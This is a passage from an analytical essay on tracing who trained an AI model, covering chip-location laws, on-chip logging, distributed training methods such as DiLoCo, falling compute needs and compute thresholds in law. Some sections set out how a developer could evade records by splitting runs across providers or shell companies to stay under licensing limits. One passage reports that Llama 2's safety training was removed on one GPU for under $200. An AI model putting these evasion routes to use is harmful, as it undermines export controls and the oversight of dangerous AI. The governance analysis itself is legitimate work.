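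It is less clear how strict the tracking would be. A congressional committee on China said the bill would require the Commerce Department to implement location verification, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. But ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* reported that the version passed by the House Foreign Affairs Committee did not force companies to build tracking technology into chips and accepted existing business practices. These accounts may differ because a company could comply through site inspections, its own written statements or signals from the chip, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). If most companies chose written statements, the law would add little to the paperwork that smugglers already falsify.

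The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor of the requirements, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, but never in writing, that the company could track its chips. Nvidia did not respond to requests for confirmation. In September the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington research group, found that using signals from the chip was the cheapest tracking option, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026).

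By 11 November the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included the act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Congress had not passed it by 3 December. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), the head of an advocacy group estimated a chance of up to 65 per cent that at least a couple of the pending chip measures would pass. Even if the act passes, it won't require anyone to record what they train, because it concerns where chips are.

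### Objections to the checks

Companies will worry that training logs could expose their secrets. Shavit proposes that they hand over only hashes at first, then open the data inside an isolated computing cluster that both sides trust. Rival states would find it difficult to build such a cluster. He also exempts consumer chips, which matters because manufacturing differences between chips can also be used to identify people. In *DRAWNAPART* (2022), Laor and colleagues used these differences to tell apart web users' devices that other tracking methods could not distinguish.

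China's cybersecurity regulator has asked Nvidia whether location features could serve as backdoors, which Nvidia denies. Nvidia's current tool can't switch a chip off, and the Chip Security Act would not add that ability. Foster plans a stricter bill under which advanced chips would need a licence to run.

Tampering is harder to deal with because the owner has the chip for years. Shavit accepts that someone with unlimited access can defeat a chip's security, and relies on inspectors finding the damage afterwards. Finding one tampered chip is enough to expose a large run, so the same sampling arithmetic applies. But inspectors need the government's permission to enter, which a state protecting its own developer probably wouldn't give.

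Millions of chips are already in use without logging. In 2023, Shavit counted hundreds of thousands of such chips and expected them to matter less as they aged, but H100s, first sold in 2022, are still in demand. Retrofitting could add logging to chips whose owners cooperate, but those owners are the least likely to be hiding a run.

American rules also don't bind Huawei or other Chinese chipmakers. Shavit hoped that an international body could monitor the few factories that make suitable chips, but this would need China's consent. Without it, a Chinese developer could avoid the logs by training on domestic chips, with some loss of performance.

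### Why the logs have to come before the run

Logs can't help trace a training run on chips that didn't have logging at the time. If Nvidia built logging into every new chip from January 2028 and an unidentified model appeared that summer, the developer might have trained it on H200s from 2024, so the absence of a matching hash in its logs wouldn't rule that developer out.

Coverage could grow quickly once it began. Within about two years of their first deliveries, Blackwell chips accounted for half of the peak computing power of all AI chips sold. If a new generation with logging spread as fast, it would soon cover most of the sites capable of a 1e27 FLOP run. The other half of the world's computing power would still far exceed that of the 3,700 H100s needed for a 1e25 FLOP run. For several years, investigators could use the logs to confirm that a suspect trained a model or to clear a company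 that volunteered its accounts, but they could not conclude from the lack of a match that a developer outside the scheme was innocent.

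## Training runs split across sites and providers

So far, the example run has used 3,700 chips in one place under one contract. A developer could also split it among several sites, either because no single site has enough chips or power, or because smaller pieces attract less attention. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), a paper on AI governance, distinguishes large companies that train across several data centres from communities that pool chips over the internet. An investigator would find quite different records in the two cases.

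### Why ordinary training keeps chips together

Chips in an ordinary run exchange data for two reasons. First, a large model doesn't fit on one chip. The weights of a 70-billion-parameter model take up 280 GB at four bytes each, and an H100 has 80 GB of memory, so several chips hold one copy of the model between them and pass intermediate results back and forth many times within each step. Second, a big run has many such copies, which must combine their changes after every step to stay identical. According to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, the chips update each other multiple times a second.

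If each step takes five seconds and the copies sit at different sites, each site would have to send the 280 GB of changes, or 2,240 gigabits, at about 450 gigabits per second without a break. Cables inside a specialised cluster can carry that. Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report*, give a top speed of 3,200 gigabits per second between machines in such clusters, compared with 0.5 to 4 over the internet links they used. Home connections upload at only about 60 megabits per second. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts the time to train a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 in the ordinary way at that speed at 5,000 years.

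### How DiLoCo lets groups of chips train apart

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, proposed a way round this at Google DeepMind. The name stands for "distributed low-communication" training. It keeps the constant exchange inside each group of chips and makes the exchange between groups rare:

1. Every group starts with the same copy of the weights and its own portion of the training data.
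2. Each group trains alone, in the ordinary way, for a set number of steps (500 in the main experiment).
3. Each group subtracts its new weights from the ones it started with, which gives its total change for the round.
4. The groups average their changes and apply the average to the shared copy. This is the outer update, and the next round starts from its result.

For k groups, the quantity they exchange is:

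average change = (1 ÷ k) × sum over all groups of (weights at the start of the round − the group's weights at the end)

For example, if one weight starts the round at 0.50 and four groups end with 0.46, 0.48, 0.47 and 0.43, it has fallen by an average of 0.04. In the simplest version, every group then starts the next round with 0.46. DiLoCo also carries forward part of the change from earlier rounds, a technique called momentum. This gave the best results in the experiments.

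With eight groups, DiLoCo needed 500 times less communication than ordinary training on the same amount of data. Its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, was also slightly lower, at 15.02 against 15.30. When the groups communicated every 1,000 steps instead of every 50, perplexity rose by only 2.9 per cent. But the models had only 60 to 400 million parameters, and in the main experiment they had already gone through 24,000 steps of ordinary training. Training from scratch gave only slightly worse results.

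Two other features matter for tracing a run. Different groups can use different kinds of chip, and the run can continue if one group drops out.

### The traffic between sites

If groups training a 70-billion-parameter model exchange changes once an hour, each sends 280 GB an hour. That is about 0.6 gigabits per second, which a good business internet connection can carry. Over 90 days, each site sends about 600 TB, nearly nine times the 68 TB of training data in the earlier example.

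Developers can shrink the exchange much further. SparseLoCo, a descendant of DiLoCo, sends only the 64 largest changes in every 4,096, or one in 64. Each takes up 14 bits instead of 32, with two for the value and 12 for its position. Together, these steps reduce the data sent by a factor of about 146. Each group keeps a running total of what it left out and adds most of it to the next round's changes, so the missing information is delayed rather than lost.

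With that compression, the hourly exchange falls from 280 GB to about 1.9 GB, or 4 megabits per second averaged over the hour. Each site would send only about 4 TB in 90 days. A provider might well overlook 4 TB leaving a customer's cluster, even if it would have noticed 600 TB.

### Runs over the internet

Several groups have trained models this way in public. The table gives the size of each run by the usual formula.

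| Run | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Chips at one time | Time spent computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6e22 | Up to 112 H100s in up to eight data centres | 83% worldwide, 96% within the US |
| Consilience (from 2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9e23 | Not given | Not given |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8e23 | Up to 160 B200s in 20 groups | 94.5% |

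Prime Intellect, an American start-up, trained INTELLECT-1 over 42 days on machines in five countries. Each group of machines trained for about 38 minutes and then exchanged weight changes with the others. The exchange typically took 103 seconds when all the machines were in the United States, and nearly eight minutes when they were also in Europe and Asia. Most departures did not stop the run, but when four of the twelve groups dropped out at once, the engineers restarted from a saved copy of the weights.

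*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, March 2026) describes its training run as the largest collaborative run of its kind. Each group of at least eight B200s trained for 20 minutes, then spent about 70 seconds exchanging model updates. The stated connection of 500 megabits per second is too slow for that, because nineteen compressed updates total about 37 GB and would take ten minutes to download. At 500 megabytes per second they would take 75 seconds, so the stated units are probably wrong.

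An average of 17 groups contributed to each round, which implies roughly 5,500 rounds, or about 80 days. At that pace, the 1e25 FLOP example would take more than four and a half years.

Covenant-72B scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta released in 2023 after training it on nearly twice as many tokens, scored 65.6. In the same comparison, INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7 and Consilience scored 24.2, about what guessing would give on four-option questions. Covenant-72B is therefore much better evidence than those two models that the method can produce a useful model, though one comparable to a three-year-old model.

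Reinforcement learning suits scattered machines better because most of the work is generating answers, which machines can do without waiting for one another. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes training a 32-billion-parameter model this way, with contributors who needed no approval to join. More than 800 machines took part, according to Epoch AI, and generating answers used four times as much compute as updating the weights. Prime Intellect, the developer, returned to centralised training for the model's successor, INTELLECT-3.

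Supercomputing centres have a different reason to pool machines, because researchers often get small allocations at several of them. *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) reports a run across three supercomputers that spent only 6 per cent of its time on communication. The model was small, and its perplexity of 34.7 was noticeably worse than the 28.2 of one trained in a single place.

### How far the method could scale

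Epoch AI found in December 2025 that the largest training runs over the internet had used about a thousandth as much compute as the largest centralised runs. Their compute had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold a year for the leading companies' runs, so they would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends held. Epoch AI doubts the trends will hold and doesn't expect internet runs to catch up this decade.

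Epoch AI considers collecting enough chips a harder problem than bandwidth, because developers have yet to combine many of the known ways to save bandwidth. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulated proteins, peaked at 2.4e18 FLOP per second. A network of that size could finish the example run in about seven weeks, but even in 100 days it would perform only 2e25 FLOP, far less than today's largest runs use. Epoch AI also makes a more generous comparison with Bitcoin, whose equipment is worth $30 billion, enough to pay for a gigawatt AI site.

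The method also loses efficiency as the number of groups grows. Epoch AI cites experiments in which going from one group to eight was equivalent to needing 1.5 times as much training compute for the same result. Extending that trend to 10,000 groups gives 6 times as much compute, though nobody has tested the method at anything like that scale.

The finished runs suggest slower growth than the long trend, though two runs are weak evidence. Covenant-72B used eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1 and came out about 16 months later, so compute grew roughly fivefold a year, no faster than at the leading companies. The example run is only about 21 times larger than Covenant-72B, so internet projects could reach 1e25 FLOP within about one year at the long-trend rate or two years at the slower rate. I expect the slower rate, since contributors have to find the chips.

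Splitting training runs across sites and providers matters for governments because many proposed rules rely on large runs taking place in a few large data centres. Epoch AI points out that such rules cannot reach models small enough to be trained over the internet.

### One company with several data centres

A large company can use several sites without any of these compromises because it can lay its own fibre. One fibre pair carrying 64 channels of 800 gigabits per second could send the 280 GB in about 0.04 seconds, which is fast enough for ordinary training, where sites exchange data at every step.

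Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* considers an extreme case, a 10 GW run split across 23 sites in the eastern United States, each next to a gas power plant with spare capacity. A 4,800 km fibre network joins the sites. Signals take about 24 milliseconds to travel that distance, and at 6 million gigabits per second an exchange for a model of 72 trillion parameters takes about 0.22 seconds. Each step takes about five seconds, so the exchanges would lengthen a 100-day run by five days at most. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 per cent of the $90 billion needed to build the data centres.

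Companies have already split training across sites on a smaller scale. According to Epoch AI, Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings, and Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-parameter model between two data centres 1,000 km apart. Microsoft plans a network for training across different regions. Epoch AI nevertheless expects companies to build the largest single campuses they can power and to link distant ones only as a last resort, because each additional link can fail.

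Splitting a run across one company's sites does little to hide who did it. The company still owns or rents all the sites, and the large fibre links between them require permits, construction crews and suppliers. But splitting the run makes the company harder for an outsider to rule out. A site with too little power for the whole run could still have hosted a fifth of it, so an investigator has to add up the power at every site the company could have connected.

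### The report that Moonshot split Kimi K3

Moonshot reportedly split a run because it couldn't get enough chips in one place. In late July 2026, The Information's *Chinese AI Startup Moonshot Seeks More Nvidia Blackwell Chips for Next Model* reported that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on Nvidia chips, including Blackwells. It cited three unnamed people with knowledge of the matter.

Asianet Newsable's *China's Moonshot Reportedly Seeks Access To More NVDA Blackwell Chips* says Moonshot combined capacity from at least two Chinese cloud providers because no single supplier had enough Blackwells, and that its engineers tuned the network between the separate data centres. Tom's Hardware's *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* adds that the machines were eight-chip servers. Neither outlet reports a reply from Moonshot. Both articles rely on The Information's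 report and its anonymous sources, so they do not independently confirm it.

Neither article gives the distance between the data centres or how often they exchanged updates. If the data centres were in the same city, Moonshot may have joined them with fast fibre and trained in the ordinary way.

The eight-chip servers also don't quite fit the trace in Kimi K3's weights, which matches the GB series that usually comes in racks of 72. The two could be consistent if Moonshot created the starting weights on a different machine. A week before the report, Michael Kratsios, a White House official, alleged that Moonshot had acquired servers with GB300 chips and used others in Thailand.

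Bloomberg gave another account at the end of July, reporting that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia chips from Alibaba's cloud, according to The Next Web. Several unnamed people identified the chips as H200s. Alibaba denied supplying H200s but didn't deny the arrangement, and declined to say which chips were involved. The cluster's location is unclear. Moonshot may have used different clusters for different stages of the work, but no public evidence confirms or rules this out.

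Two providers in China would each hold records of part of the run. If Unemployment Labs' best estimate of 2,000 to 3,000 chips is right and the run was split evenly, each provider would see a customer using 1,000 to 1,500. An investigator would need both sets of records to measure the run, and Chinese law makes it hard for a foreign court to get either set. However, people who knew about the arrangement described it to reporters, and joining two companies' data centres probably meant that more people knew.

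### What five providers' records would show

If the developer of the example model rented from five providers instead of one, each would supply 740 chips, assuming no loss of efficiency. If the efficiency loss that Epoch AI cites for eight groups shrinks smoothly as the number of groups falls, a run split across five would need about 37 per cent more compute in total.

| | One provider | Each of five, no loss | Each of five, 37% more compute |
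|---|---|---|---|
| H100s | 3,700 | 740 | 1,010 |
| Chip-hours over 90 days | 7.9 million | 1.6 million | 2.2 million |
| Power | 5 MW | 1 MW | 1.4 MW |
| Rent at $2.74 an hour | $22 million | $4.4 million | $6 million |

#### The limit in the November 2026 rule

A customer with 740 H100s would be just under the remote-access rule's limit of about 758. Five groups training one model share a workload, so the rule would count their sites together as linked data centres.

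But the seller of the chips needs a licence only if it has "knowledge" of the restricted use. A provider with one modest customer may not know that four other companies host the rest of the job, so counting the sites together depends on someone noticing the connection. The efficiency loss may do more to stop a careful evader. At 1,010 chips per site, the developer would be over the limit at every site and would need eight sites, or a longer run, to get back under.

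#### Customer files and billing

Splitting a 3,700-chip run evenly across five providers makes an unknown developer harder to find, because many more customers rent 740 chips than 3,700. But it can make a known suspect easier to catch. If each provider independently has a 30 per cent chance of keeping useful records and handing them over, the chance that at least one does so is 83 per cent, so an investigator is more likely to learn that the suspect rented chips for the run. The chance that all five do is only about 0.2 per cent, so the investigator is very unlikely to be able to prove the run's full size.

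That advantage disappears if the developer signs each contract through a different shell company. The investigator then has to show that the five customers are the same developer, and the timing of their work may help. Matching pauses are much stronger evidence than matching contract dates, since many rentals start on the first of the month. In a run like INTELLECT-1, every group stops for several minutes at the same moment, dozens of times a day, which unrelated customers would not do.

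An ordinary electricity meter might record these pauses, though it can't record the rapid swings of a normal run. If the chips drop to half power for eight minutes, a 15-minute reading could fall by about a quarter. Covenant-72B's 70-second pauses would lower the reading much less. A newer version of DiLoCo runs the exchange while the chips compute, which hides the pauses almost entirely.

#### Network traffic and the companies that carry it

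Traffic between clusters can reveal that customers are working together, but the groups don't have to connect directly. In the Covenant-72B run, each group uploaded its changes to the model to online storage run by Cloudflare, an American internet company, and downloaded the other groups' changes from there. A compute provider's logs would show a customer using Cloudflare, as many others do.

The intermediary's records could cover every group in the run, including the time and size of each upload, which no single provider could supply. INTELLECT-1 connected its machines through a private network from another company, Tailscale, which presumably knew which accounts and machines belonged to the network. A developer that wants to hide could run its own relay server, but someone would have to rent that server, which could also leave a record.

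#### Sales and shipping records

The 2.7 million Hopper chips sold in 2024 could be divided into about 3,650 lots of 740 chips, five times the number of 3,700-chip lots. Invoices therefore rule out even fewer owners when the lots are smaller.

Spreading a run over several countries may create new paperwork. According to the National Law Review, the November rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Sellers don't need the licence if the end user or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States, but they must then report each month who was involved, which chips they sent and how many. The requirement applies to new shipments, so chips already in those countries would have left no such record.

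#### Buildings, weights and chip logs

A 1 MW group could fit in a corner of an existing data centre, where satellite images would not help identify it. Investigators also can't rule out a site from its electricity use unless they know how many sites the run used.

The hardware trace in a model's weights reflects only the machine that generated the starting values. In a split run, one group has to generate these values and send them to the others, or all groups must start from identical copies. If the group that generated them used Blackwells and the groups at four other providers used H100s, the weights would point to Blackwells, and an investigator could look for the wrong machines at those four providers.

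Splitting a run would weaken random inspection of chip logs the least, because the sampling doesn't depend on whose building the chips are in. A split run is also less efficient and needs more chips, which gives inspectors more chances to sample one. Under DiLoCo, each group of chips holds a complete copy of the model, so a log from any site could link the model to the run. But the training history would have to cover each group separately, because the copies drift apart between exchanges. Pluralis, another start-up, gives each machine only part of the model, so a machine's log would match only that part.

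### Who "trained" a model that hundreds of people helped to train

Public training runs can leave plenty of evidence and still be hard to attribute. INTELLECT-1 had a live dashboard, and Jaghouar and colleagues thank the 30 contributors of computing power, who include companies such as Hugging Face and many people known only by an online handle. An investigator could trace every machine to these 30 contributors and still not identify the party responsible for the run.

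If the trainer is whoever decided on the run and directed it, then Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1. It led the project and wrote the training software, while the contributors mostly provided computing power for free.

Covenant-72B is a less clear case, because anyone with the right hardware could join the run. At least 70 participants contributed, and a blockchain, a public ledger that is hard to alter, recorded their account numbers. That record may last longer than any cloud provider's logs, but account numbers can be transferred and don't identify anyone. Software assigned each participant its data, scored its work and chose up to 20 contributions per round, and a reward system paid those who did well. A participant could therefore supply chips for weeks without making any decision about the model.

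Covenant AI, the company behind the project, changed the training schedule when fewer participants joined than it had planned for, and reduced the size of the outer updates when progress stalled late in the run. Evidence of who could make such changes is probably the best guide to who directed a public run. An investigator would look for it in code repositories and administrator accounts rather than chip records.

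INTELLECT-2 also complicates attribution because it started from QwQ-32B, a finished model from Alibaba. Alibaba directed the original run, Prime Intellect directed the further training, and strangers supplied most of the compute for that further training. An investigator using a company register would reach a different country depending on which of them they considered the "trainer".

Tracing would be harder if a government supplied chips to a public run under an invented handle, because its share of the chips would not show who was in charge. Participants in a run like Covenant-72B also hold the whole model after every round, so one of them could take the weights halfway through, finish the training privately and publish the result under another name. Every other participant would have had the same opportunity.

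If token holders voted on the data and the schedule, and no company kept the power to intervene, I don't think the definition would give a clear answer. A court would probably look at who wrote the software and who paid the rewards, and chip records would be its least useful evidence.

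## Falling compute needs and the growing number of possible developers

A developer can avoid large clusters by splitting a run or by training the same model with less compute. Although the largest training runs keep growing, the compute needed to reach any given level of capability keeps falling.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for the leading language models has grown about 5 times a year since 2020. The largest run known to Epoch AI in July 2026, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5e26 FLOP. At 35 per cent utilisation, a run of that size would need about 184,000 H100s for 90 days.

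*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) uses data on 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It found that the compute used to train the top-scoring model rose by a factor of nearly 5,000 over that period. The least compute any major developer used to score 15 per cent on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, fell by a factor of 50, from about 1.3e23 FLOP to 2.5e21.

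The first trend makes it easier to find who trained the most capable new model, but the second makes it harder to find who trained a model that matches the best of a year or two ago.

### Why the same capability takes less compute

Developers have found algorithms that need less compute. Epoch AI's opinion piece *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes an experiment comparing the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design, the LSTM. The transformer needed 6.3 times less compute for the same result at 1e15 FLOP, and 26 times less at 3e16 FLOP.

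Developers also train models on better data. Early models learned from web pages with little filtering, but developers now filter web text heavily and add text written by other models. Epoch AI's piece suggests that data may explain more of the improvement than algorithms do.

A smaller model can also learn from a larger one's answers, which is called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's capabilities with 3 per cent of its training compute. The 3 per cent excludes the compute used to train the larger model. Distillation may leave its own record, because a developer that buys millions of answers from a commercial service has an account and payment history there.

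Chip performance per dollar has also grown by 49 per cent a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI's dashboard, so the same computation costs less than half as much after two years. The November 2026 remote-access rule counts computing power rather than chips, so newer chips make a run cheaper without bringing it under the rule's limit.

### Estimates of how fast compute needs fall

The most familiar estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls by a factor of 3 each year. It comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues, which used data from 2012 to 2023 and covered only pre-training, the main run on large amounts of text. Using updated data, Epoch AI gives a 95 per cent range of 1.5 to 64 for this factor.

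Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at about 6 times a year. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability, then fitted this relationship:

capability = k × log(training FLOP) + b

The number k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the algorithms and data. When b rises, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of exp(rise in b ÷ k). Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year and k averaged 0.168, so the compute needed fell by a factor of exp(1.77), or about 6, each year.

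Because k is in the exponent, a small error in it changes the estimate a great deal. Ho and colleagues could measure k only on 12 models from three generations of Meta's Llama family. Llama 2 implies that compute needs fall by a factor of 4 a year, while Llama 3.1 implies a factor of 20. The full range of their estimates is a factor of 1 to 50 a year.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses a simpler method. Aaron Scher grouped models released between 2023 and 2025 by their scores on an index of ten benchmarks. For each score, he drew a line through the models that set a new record for the least training compute. On the median line, training compute falls by a factor of 16 each year. In an average that gives more weight to the scores he trusts most, it falls by a factor of nearly 60.

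He also compared two Alibaba models, Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. The second came out about seven and a half months later and did better on benchmarks with roughly a tenth of the training compute, equivalent to a reduction of about 40-fold per year.

Scher's lines vary widely. When he used only the most reliable compute figures, the slowest fell by a factor of 1.2 a year and the fastest by more than 19,000. Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher and co-author of the 6-times estimate, called the method unreliable and argued that newer models score higher partly because developers train them for the benchmarks. He suspected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, accounted for the result. When Scher removed both, the median stayed at 16 times a year. Shah withdrew that objection and agreed that 3 times a year is too low for this measure. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually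 be 60× per Year* gives Scher's best guess as 20 times a year, with an 80 per cent range of 2 to 200.

| Estimate | Fall in compute per year | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3 times | Stops in 2023 and covers only pre-training |
| Mertens and colleagues, shared progress | About 3.4 times (7.5 times from early 2023 to late 2024) | Leaves out gains particular to one developer |
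| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6 times (1–50) | Depends on 12 Llama models |
| Epoch AI's opinion piece | 10 times (2–50) | One researcher's judgement |
| MIRI | 16–60 times | Sensitive to unusual models and to training for benchmarks |

MIRI's measure is closest to what an investigator needs for attribution, which is the smallest training run that could have produced a model, whatever shortcuts the developer took. It includes distilled models, which the 2025 paper by Ho and colleagues tries to exclude. But MIRI's figures mostly cover pre-training compute, so they understate the total for models that had a lot of training afterwards.

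Estimates of efficiency progress still differ by an order of magnitude, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, late October 2026).

### What happens to the 3,700-chip run

Suppose a capability takes a training run of 1e25 FLOP today, or about 3,700 H100s for 90 days. The table shows what the same capability would take two years later, and when the run would first need fewer than 758 H100s, the number that reaches the limit in the remote-access rule.

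| Fall per year | FLOP after two years | H100s for 90 days | Power | Rent at $2.74 an hour | Time until under 758 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.1e24 | 410 | 0.6 MW | $2.4 million | 17 months |
| 6 times | 2.8e23 | 100 | 140 kW | $600,000 | 11 months |
| 16 times | 3.9e22 | 14 | 20 kW | $85,000 | 7 months |
| 60 times | 2.8e21 | 1 | 1.4 kW | $6,000 | 5 months |

A run on 14 chips fits in two servers. It would not show up in satellite images, and a utility would not notice its power use. A cloud provider would have little reason to investigate the customer.

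The lower rows are the least reliable because they assume that progress helps small runs as much as large ones. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that algorithmic progress so far has mostly favoured large runs, and the LSTM comparison supports this. Ho and colleagues made the same assumption because they lacked the data to test it. The 410-chip figure is therefore reasonable for planning, but the single-chip figure mainly shows the risk of extrapolating.

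Even a range of 3 to 16 times a year leaves an investigator with a wide estimate. A model found in 2028 that performs like a 1e25 FLOP model from 2026 could have taken anywhere from 4e22 to 1.1e24 FLOP to train, a 28-fold range. Efficiency also varies among models from the same developer. Mertens and colleagues found that, after allowing for developer and release date, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency turned compute into benchmark scores 41 times more efficiently than those at the 10th. A benchmark score is therefore weak evidence of how many chips to look for.

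### How many organisations own enough chips

As training runs get smaller, the number of chip owners that could have hosted one also grows. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* groups smaller owners as "Other", so it doesn't count them directly. A rough count is possible from the earlier estimate that unlisted owners bought about 675,000 Hopper chips in 2024.

Dividing those chips into equal lots gives the largest possible number of owners. The true number is much lower because some owners have far more chips than others. The last column assumes a pattern often found in the sizes of firms and cities, in which the second-largest owner has half as many chips as the largest, the third-largest has a third as many, and so on. If the largest owner has 60,000 chips, the total is about 695,000.

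| H100s needed | Unlisted owners, at most | Unlisted owners under the uneven pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 3,700 | 180 | 16 |
| 758 | 890 | 80 |
| 410 | 1,650 | 150 |
| 100 | 6,750 | 600 |
| 14 | 48,000 | 4,300 |

Perhaps 80 to 900 organisations outside China, plus the five hyperscalers, CoreWeave and xAI, had enough chips from that year's sales to reach the 758-chip threshold. The pattern is an assumption, so only the rough scale is worth relying on. An investigator could write to 100 owners but not to thousands.

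The actual list of possible developers is longer because it includes customers who rent chips. If 5,000 customers had rented enough chips for a run, the earlier test with a 5 per cent error rate would wrongly flag about 250 of them.

### Compute thresholds in law

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 1e25 FLOP. Its developer must notify the European Commission and keep documentation that includes the compute used and the training time. Developers of smaller models must also keep such documentation unless they release the model under a free and open-source licence. An open-weight model of unknown origin below the threshold may therefore have no such documentation.

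California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 1e26 FLOP. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, uses the same threshold. These laws mainly concern safety plans and incident reports, and they don't require developers to record which chips they used for training.

All three laws place duties on developers, so they produce little evidence about a developer that hides. The remote-access rule instead places duties on chip sellers and data-centre operators, and has a lower limit, equivalent to about 2e24 FLOP over a 90-day run.

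The main argument for using compute as a trigger is that it can be measured before anyone has tested the model, because a provider knows how many chip-hours a customer has used. Compute is also a fair guide to capability among the newest models. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 per cent of the performance of the highest-scoring models to the scale of their training.

The first argument against this kind of tracing is that a fixed compute threshold covers more and more models. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects between 61 and 528 notable models above 1e26 FLOP by 2030, depending on investment. It counts a base model and the versions further trained from it as one model, because the versions are hard to track, so the number of separate products would be larger.

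The same threshold also misses models that reach a dangerous capability with less compute. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) warns that governments would have to keep lowering a threshold to cover such models, and that some runs would move to small, unmonitored clusters. He thinks limits on compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer GPU could train a catastrophically dangerous model. He considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, since nobody can make researchers forget a method.

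Epoch AI notes that regulators may need to raise a compute threshold to keep the number of covered models manageable, while Barnett wants to be able to lower it as capabilities require less compute. These aims conflict in a law that requires safety testing, because testing hundreds of small models would be expensive. They conflict much less in a rule that only requires providers to keep records, because chip readings cost so little to store. Governments could set one threshold for testing and a far lower one, in chip-hours per customer, for keeping logs.

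A low threshold would still reduce privacy, because providers would hold detailed records on thousands of universities and small companies that had done nothing suspicious. Like logging built into chips, the threshold would also have to be in place before the run.

### Fine-tuning, which needs almost no compute

Falling compute needs make training gradually cheaper. Anyone who starts from published weights can skip the main run entirely.

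Training a downloaded open-weight model with 100 billion parameters on a billion tokens of harmful material takes 6e20 FLOP by the usual formula, less than a ten-thousandth of the compute used in the original run. Three servers with 24 H100s in total could do it in about 20 hours, for roughly $1,300. Those chips are 3 per cent of the limit in the remote-access rule.

Some changes cost even less. In 2023 Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish used a single GPU and under $200 to remove most of the safety training from Meta's Llama 2-Chat models, the largest of which has 70 billion parameters.

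As with the start-up's chatbot in the earlier example, the invoices for thousands of chips and any surviving starting values would then lead to the laboratory that published the weights, not to whoever made the model harmful.

Compute thresholds don't help much either. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. For a 1e25 FLOP model, that is 3.3e24 FLOP, about 5,500 times the compute used in this example.

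By comparing the harmful model with the published original, an investigator may still learn which weights changed, and so how the fine-tuning was done. To identify who did it, she would have to rely on ordinary records, such as the account that uploaded the model, the address that downloaded the original, a card payment for a small server, or messages between the people involved. A careful person could avoid leaving most of these records by working on machines they already own.

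### How long compute evidence lasts after an advance

The newest and most capable models still need very large clusters, which few companies have. The 184,000 H100s in the Grok 4 calculation are about a tenth of what Epoch AI estimates OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calculates that the largest runs could use about 3,000 times more compute by 2030 if their growth continues. Such runs would be easier to connect to a site, a power supply and a small group of possible developers than any run so far.

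Compute evidence is therefore strongest just after an advance and weakens as others learn to repeat it with less compute. For a capability that first appears in a 5e26 FLOP run, the table shows when someone could reproduce it from scratch below each compute threshold.

| Line | At 3 times a year | At 6 times a year | At 16 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1e26 FLOP (California and New York) | 18 months | 11 months | 7 months |
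| 1e25 FLOP (European Union) | 3.6 years | 2.2 years | 1.4 years |
| 758 H100s for 90 days | 5 years | 3.1 years | 2 years |

On these figures, an investigator would have two to five years before anyone could train a model with that capability from scratch on so few chips. Training for a year instead of 90 days would shorten that period, since the same chips would do four times as much work.

In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best models of any kind by about three months on average. If that gap has stayed similar, anyone can fine-tune a model close to the leading ones within months of an advance, long before they could afford to train one from scratch.

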